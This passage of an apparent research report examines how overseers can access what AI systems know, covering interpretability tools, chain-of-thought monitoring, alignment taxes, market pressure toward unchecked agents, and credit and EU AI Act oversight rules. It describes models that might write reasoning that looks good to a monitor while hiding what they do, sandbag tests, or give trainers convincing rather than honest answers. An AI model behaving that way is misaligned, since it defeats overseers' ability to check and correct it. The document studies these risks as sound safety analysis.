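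AI does much better at research when an experiment produces a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, all of which public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

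*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments for a given problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computation for experiments, though the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37), and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. On this measure, the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

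Choosing the problem seems to be harder for AI, at least by human standards. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans in political economy with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

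AI is quickly getting better at producing things that score well, but is improving more slowly, if at all, at the judgments an overseer would need help with when there is no score. This is bad for overseers because an amplified overseer built from today's models could check experiments and proofs very well but would add little to a person's judgment about which experiments are worth doing.

### Teaching people what the system knows

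An overseer can also learn from the system directly. In the best-known attempt, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) took concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four chess grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns every chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in these numbers that separate AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from those it considered and rejected. They found each direction by solving for a list of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that gives the chosen line a higher weighted total than the rejected line. Each direction is a candidate concept, though it has no name and may not match any idea players already have.

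Most candidate concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The concept also had to describe AlphaZero's games better than human games. The grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions without help. They then saw AlphaZero's lines of play for some positions, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts.

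All four grandmasters solved more positions after the lesson than before, though by different amounts. A person can therefore learn some of an opaque system's knowledge from examples, without any explanation in words. But four is a very small sample, and the study compared each player's scores before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players were also among the best in the world at chess, and an average manager may not learn as much from an AI system that runs companies.

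The study doesn't show how much of the gap teaching can close. The filters removed concepts that the student network couldn't learn, and those may include much of what makes AlphaZero strong. Learning a few concepts doesn't enable a grandmaster to beat it. Teaching is also slow, and a person who needed an hour for each concept could not have kept up with AlphaGo Zero's few days of training.

Teaching may also fail to make the overseer a better judge. The grandmasters were scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which was a good standard because AlphaZero wins its games. A system that taught people to recognize good mergers would teach them to favor the mergers it rates highly. If those mergers merely look good to boards of directors, the overseer would learn to make the same mistakes as the system, and nobody would find out until the results came in.

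### Asking the system, or reading its network

Training the system to tell people what it knows would be quicker. But developers can't check all of its reports, so training may favor a model that gives whatever answer the developers find convincing.

Christiano explained in a 2020 essay why training may even find such a model more easily than an honest one. The honest model needs extra machinery to put what it knows into words, while the other model only has to replace each question with a question about its trainers. Once it understands its trainers well, it will score at least as well as the honest model, and better whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to them. Christiano had some hope that a model from one stage of training could help check the model at the next, but he did not know how to make this work.

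*Interpretability* researchers try to avoid this problem by reading a network's internal numbers instead of relying on what it reports. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain completely how its models work, in terms of parts that people can understand, but this proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that the team was now prioritizing work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

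Anthropic had more success with translating a model's internal activity into text, and it uses such tools to monitor its models. One of these tools, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how small changes in the internal numbers at each layer of the network would affect the words the model goes on to produce. Averaging this over many pieces of text gives a fixed table for each layer, which converts the activity there into a list of words. If someone asks which currency people use in the country where Mozart was born, the list might include "Austria" before the model has written anything.

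Some pieces of text distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sorted the network's activity into clusters, made a separate table for each, and gave little weight to clusters that produced poor readings. The improved lens more reliably detected the intermediate facts a model used in its reasoning. It takes very little compute to run, since it needs only one table per layer. If such tools were reliable, they would let an overseer read unwritten reasoning with almost no loss of performance.

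Methods that translate a model's internal state into a list of words are not reliable yet, and Anthropic's team does not consider them good enough to be a main line of defense. Even an accurate list may be hard to interpret, because a word such as "camera" could appear whether a system plans to tamper with a camera or repair one. A list of words can also only express ideas that people have words for. It might show that a model is using the concept of Austria, but the pattern a model uses to predict the stock market correctly may not match any word.

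Interpretability tools have to improve quickly just to make up for what overseers are losing as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whether the lack of a full explanation matters depends on how much an overseer has to understand. Christiano's standard requires the overseer to know the facts the model knows, which is less than full understanding. Dai had suggested a lower standard, understanding just enough to rule out that the model was doing something malicious. A tool that only flagged deception could prevent disasters, but it wouldn't help an overseer recognize a good merger, so the restricted system would still miss the opportunity.

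### Whether safety has to cost performance

None of these methods comes close to giving the overseer everything a system knows. In 2020 Christiano thought the difficulty went beyond amplification and debate, and that no known approach made progress on it in theory. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to build on. But he saw a significant chance that researchers would need completely different ideas, and he wanted them to find out as soon as possible whether they did.

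Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed his essay, was more pessimistic. She thought it likely that safety and performance inevitably trade off, so that any method of getting at a system's knowledge would either reduce performance again or give the system a new way to do harm. She compared an AI whose goal is to make paperclips with one trained to imitate a person who has AI assistants. The paperclip AI can use everything it knows to pursue its goal, while the imitator has to work out what the person would have concluded and can use only the knowledge that person would have found. This extra step reduces performance somewhat, even if the imitation is perfect.

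Kosoy is probably right that giving the overseer the system's knowledge always brings some competitive disadvantage, but the disadvantage can be very small. A Lean proof takes extra work and a large computer, and the checker could be faulty, but the proof lets an overseer accept results from even a very opaque system. Kim and Lee's translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy and needed roughly one extra text per answer. A firm could accept that and still compete in most markets. The disadvantage is large where there is no proof or answer key, and there Kosoy's pessimism fits the evidence better. The grandmasters learned only a few concepts, and the models in TASTE did little better than guessing.

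Kosoy hoped for a period in which people run superhuman AI systems that share their goals and nobody runs a dangerous one. She thought people could use that time to build defenses. She accepted that safe systems are weaker, and her plan relies on keeping the stronger ones out of the competition until those defenses are built.

In a 2020 reply to Christiano, Alex Flint blamed the way developers build AI. He read the essay as a general argument against developers searching for systems that produce the right outputs without understanding how those systems work. Any such search can produce knowledge that nobody can access. Flint proposed understanding the systems instead, so that developers do not depend on search.

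Designed systems can be strong. ECMWF's physics-based weather model is only slightly worse than its machine-learned one, but weather centers already had good equations to start from. Understanding a network after it has been trained is a different task, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from trying to understand one fully.

The verified software suggests a compromise that neither Flint nor Christiano discussed in 2020, in which the restriction applies to the finished product and developers can use any system to create it. Claude, an opaque product of search, wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, and in the same project it wrote and repaired programs whose properties a checker could then confirm. An overseer who runs one of these checked programs doesn't have to trust Claude's instincts about the properties the proof covers, because Claude is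 no longer involved when the program runs.

This works for tasks that an ordinary program can do. People can't yet replace AlphaGo Zero this way, even though the rules of Go define winning exactly and formally. Nobody knows how to write a program that judges Go positions as well as AlphaGo Zero's network does and whose judgments people can follow.

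## Whether markets and rules reward unchecked systems

When the checkable version of a product performs worse than the opaque one, a firm has to decide which to sell. In 2018 Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason AI was a problem. If everyone's property were completely secure, people who disliked the risk could keep what they had and ignore what others built. A firm can't ignore its rivals, because its customers may leave. The pressure depends on how much customers care about the difference in performance and whether the law lets a rival sell the opaque version.

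### Systems that act and systems that only advise

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that the pressure to adopt unchecked systems is strong. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed that AI remain a *tool* like Google Maps. Google Maps displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An *agent* would carry out the plan itself.

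Gwern expects agents to displace tools partly because people are slow. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system needs to make a decision, no improvement to the rest of the system can make it more than twice as fast. Human checking becomes a greater disadvantage as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes an hour to draft a contract and a lawyer takes another hour to check it. Removing the lawyer halves the time. If the AI then becomes ten times as fast, a contract takes 66 minutes with the lawyer and 6 without, so removing the lawyer makes the process 11 times as fast. At that point a firm might accept somewhat worse contracts from the AI.

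People who check an AI's work also lose the skill to do it, as drivers do when they always follow GPS directions. Gwern finds that in chess games between teams of people and computers, from about 2007 the winners increasingly won because the people on the other team made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that agents learn more than tools. A system that studies a fixed set of random robot-arm movements may never see a successful grip, while one that controls the arm can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

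Gwern's distinction between tools and agents differs from the one between restricted and outcome-optimized systems, because a driver can follow a tool's route without knowing why it is fast, and an overseer can limit an agent to actions the overseer understands. A restricted system doesn't need a person to approve every action, because developers can apply the overseer's judgment during training or to a sample of the output. If the lawyer checks one contract in ten, checking adds an average of 6 minutes per contract, and removing it only doubles the speed. Gwern's point about speed is therefore strongest against a rule that a person must approve everything. The point about learning applies more directly to restricted systems, because a system that learns from results can find actions no overseer would have thought of.

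Companies have largely behaved as Gwern predicted. YouTube had a program that predicted the next video a user would watch, and replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. This shows that customers want AI to do work for them, but they may still care whether anyone can check that work.

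High-frequency trading, one of Gwern's examples, shows that a market can have both fast agents and rules. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm merged with a rival the next year. American regulations already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits, and regulators fined Knight $12 million for having inadequate ones. Programs still make trades much faster than any person could approve them, and the rules require every broker to keep the programs within limits but don't require anyone to know why a program makes a particular trade.

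Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which the essay lists as an opposing work, argues that specialized tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents.

### How much extra cost customers tolerate

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagined several companies that started with equally capable language models. If one made its model safer by giving up some ability, customers who needed that ability would go to a competitor. Leike thought that being even 10 percent more expensive might also lose a company many customers in the long run, especially since businesses that build on a language model can easily switch to another. Even a company without competitors would have some reason to avoid an alignment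 tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay loses revenue.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer such measures, and more people adopted them. But as Leike pointed out, this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, which may have attracted users regardless of its safety measures. The case is also little evidence about systems whose knowledge can't be checked, because DALL·E 2's users could see for themselves whether a picture was good. Some of them were put off because the product would not make certain pictures.

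A 10 percent threshold also seems low for a market where prices fall as quickly as Gundlach and colleagues found. At that rate, a company that charges 10 percent more than its rival is charging the rival's price from two or three weeks earlier. Many customers take longer than that to try a new model. The threshold is more plausible for a business that runs the same simple task millions of times and checks its bill every month.

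### Whether buyers pay for checkability

Making a model safer can also attract customers. OpenAI asked people to compare answers from InstructGPT and the original GPT-3. On average, they significantly preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, even though the larger model received worked examples. GPT-3 only continued text, while InstructGPT was trained to do what the user asked. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was negative. He added that the comparison did not account for content restrictions, which might have made InstructGPT less attractive.

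Training models to follow instructions no longer gives any leading company an advantage, since they all do it. The earlier result also doesn't compare a restricted system with an outcome-optimized one. InstructGPT resembled a restricted system in that it learned from people's judgments of its answers, but developers had trained the raw GPT-3 to predict text, not to achieve results. Customers were paying for a model that helped them, and being able to check its work was at most a side benefit.

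DeepSeek came closer to giving up performance for checkability when it made R1's reasoning more readable and accepted slightly worse results. However, a reader who likes clear reasoning may not know whether that reasoning produced the answer. If customers reward an explanation for being pleasant to read, the same problem arises as when the overseer rewards the convincing explanation of why Bob refused ice cream.

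Customers are even less likely to pay for checks that would reveal slow damage. A buyer who compared the reported profits of the two firms in the earlier example would have chosen the one that was using up its customers' goodwill. In a comment under his 2019 essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano wrote that he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Such an AI doesn't have to outcompete its owners for resources they have chosen to give it.

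Insurance could make checkability profitable even if customers ignored it. Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster, and a disaster would cost $1 million. By the 3/*n* rule, the true risk could still be about 0.3 percent per decision, so a cautious insurer with only this record might charge up to $3,000 for each decision. If an overseer could check the system's reasons and show that the risk was at most 0.01 percent, the premium could fall to about $100. A system restricted to acting on knowledge an overseer can check could then be cheaper overall, even if it performed worse. This works only if the firm would otherwise have to pay for the disaster, and only if the insurer can distinguish sound checking from checking that merely looks convincing.

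### Reasons for refusing a loan

Laws can require systems to be checkable whether or not buyers want it, and a law that covers a whole market needn't put any one firm at a disadvantage. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision.

The *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation published by the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender's stated reasons for denying credit to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. If the scoring system used the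 age of the applicant's car, the notice must list that factor, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

The rule therefore requires a lender to identify the facts that led to a refusal, but not to explain why they mattered. The lender may act on a pattern that nobody understands, but it would break the rule if it gave a plausible reason based on other facts.

Identifying the facts that led to a refusal is easy if the lender adds up points for each factor. One method the CFPB accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed. Identifying the facts is harder with a neural network, where the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has a low income and has recently moved, but would have accepted the same person with either a higher income or a longer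 stay at their address. Neither fact alone would have led to the refusal, and different methods of explanation may rank them differently.

The CFPB once told lenders, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Lenders could not use their failure to understand their own model as a defense. They could use a separate method to explain the model's decisions afterwards, but only if they could confirm that the explanations were accurate, which the agency thought might be impossible for some opaque models.

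The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The underlying regulation still requires accurate reasons, but the agency's explicit warning to lenders about opaque models is gone. The CFPB changed the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. One of them, in force since July 21, removed the "effects test," which could make a lender liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it. Because that test judged a model by its results, it was especially useful for models whose reasons nobody could follow.

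A rule that lenders must give reasons costs them little if Rudin is right that simple models do about as well as opaque ones on tables of personal data. The rule is also fairly easy to enforce, because a person who is refused a loan expects a letter and can complain if the reasons look wrong. But it covers only refusals and other decisions that hurt the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain why its model approved a loan, even if the loan turns out to be a mistake.

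### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems instead of reasons for each decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring and employment screening, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

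Article 14 doesn't require the system to report its true reasons. A bank could in principle comply with a network that nobody can fully explain, provided that its staff know where the network tends to fail and can overrule it. The law therefore permits what this report calls outcome-optimized systems, but requires that someone be able to intervene. This is much less burdensome than approving every action, and it may reduce performance only slightly. It also gives weaker protection, because staff who can't tell a good decision from a bad one don't know when to intervene.

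The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This requirement is close to the rule for a restricted system, and it is practical because people can compare two faces without knowing how the software matched them.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly harm them. Article 86, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the organization that used the AI to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken." A bank could perhaps comply by explaining that a credit score had been decisive, without explaining what produced the score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues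 that the explanation should also cover the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. That would go further than the American rule, which doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor counted.

The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The delay covers the whole group of duties that includes Article 14 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the sections). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates:

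| Kind of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI covered by existing EU product laws | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | Compliance by August 2, 2030 |

A listed system that is on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. A firm that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can therefore avoid the duties by leaving it largely unchanged, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to comply immediately. This favors the older, less supervised product, though a firm that never improves its system may lose customers. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so European governments will eventually have to buy systems that people can oversee.

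The American and European rules do not cover most of the decisions in Christiano's argument. They protect individuals affected by decisions about loans, jobs and public services. A company that lets an AI system choose its investments or plan how it competes with other firms usually does not have to explain those decisions to anyone.

### What developers promise

Developers can also restrain themselves. OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on a model's chain of thought, because the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor but hides what it is doing. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also commit the company to publishing monitorability results with each new frontier reasoning model. They released many of the tests so that other developers could do the same.

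OpenAI's promise to publish lasts only as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy. If written reasoning stops being informative, OpenAI can stop reporting on it, just when outsiders would most want to know what had replaced it. The commitment also concerns what a monitor can predict, not whether the reasoning is complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. This omission is harmless because the monitor also knows that fact, but the same defense doesn't cover uncheckable knowledge, which the monitor lacks by definition.

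Even measuring monitorability is difficult. One of OpenAI's tests covers *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Guan and colleagues found that a model had almost stopped sandbagging in this test late in a large training run, so the apparent decline in monitoring at that point mostly reflected random variation. A company that promises to keep monitorability above some level could therefore break its promise, or appear to keep it, because of noise.

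A developer could instead promise to put human control above results, for example by training its models to accept being shut down even in the middle of a task. The models would perform worse whenever control and results conflicted. People may still be unable to follow a model's reasons for acting, so they might not know when to shut it down. The developer's competitors would also remain free to put results first.

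### Stopping a strategy instead of matching it

Rules that bind every developer are an alternative to outcompeting unchecked systems. Christiano observed that a majority doesn't have to match a strategy it can prevent. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Dai pointed out that if it is too hard to build aligned AI systems that can match unaligned ones, it may make more sense for researchers to help governments coordinate to keep unaligned systems from arising.

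Leike wrote that companies in a very competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes if nobody enforces common standards. If a rule imposes the same 10 percent tax on every company it covers, those companies no longer lose customers to each other for complying. Customers may still buy less AI overall, and developers in countries without the rule may gain.

Whether a rule can remove the competitive advantage of unchecked systems depends largely on whether outsiders can see when someone breaks it. An applicant who is refused without a reason can complain, and an exchange has a record of every order. An AI system that plans a company's strategy for reasons nobody can check leaves no comparable evidence, so regulators would have to inspect how the company trains and uses its systems. The larger the advantage from breaking the rule, the more reason a company would have to break it and hide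 that it had done so, which would make the rule harder to enforce.

### Research that does not have to compete

Some uses of AI can bear a much larger alignment tax than the market would allow. Leike's main example is alignment research. Companies can share its results, so a system that does this research doesn't have to beat a rival's system on price.

Suppose that each new AI model needs some alignment research, which AI systems could do for 1 percent of the cost of developing the model. A performance tax of 1,000 percent would raise this to 11 percent, which a developer could probably accept. A tax of 10,000 percent would raise it to 101 percent, slightly more than the cost of developing the model. Alternatively, a single solution may work for all future models, so people would have to pay for it only once. If finding it would cost $1 billion without the tax and people were willing to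 spend $200 billion, they could pay a hundred times as much and still have half the money left. Leike concluded that a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable.

He attached two conditions. First, the research can't take too long, because more capable systems may arrive before it is finished, and then somebody would have to slow AI development down. Second, the handicap of safe systems can't be much larger in each new generation than in the last. If the extra computation they needed doubled every generation, it would be 32 times as high after five generations. Something like this could happen under the regress that Christiano described to Dai.

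A more basic problem is that extra computation doesn't necessarily improve judgment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a new system is safe, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of what the paper calls *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear standard of success, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some of them. For instance, researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable system would do something catastrophic, so they have to run safer tests and judge what the results imply.

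If developers train AI systems to win human approval on safety research that is hard to check, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people miss. The systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers won't be looking for them. And a method for making very capable systems safe may depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns learned from enormous amounts of data, that people can't evaluate. Safety research would then itself rely on knowledge that no overseer can check.

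Evidence is also hard to combine when its errors may be related. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each had a 20 percent chance of concluding this if the system were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a dangerous system is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is false in a way that would make them all wrong, the chance is at least one in ten. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they share their training. Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that existing forms of amplification and debate are enough. These methods can split a question into parts, but they have no good way to combine uncertain and related answers.

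In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. People could test the particle accelerator, for example, by building it. Alignment researchers may not have a safe equivalent, because they would have to release a system to find out whether its safety assessment was overconfident, and that might be catastrophic if the assessment were wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to study the problem before then. Researchers could give AI systems tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and measure how much different oversight methods help the non-expert. They could have one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to try to find them. They could also train an AI system to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check, and score these studies by how well another system can predict the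 original findings from them.
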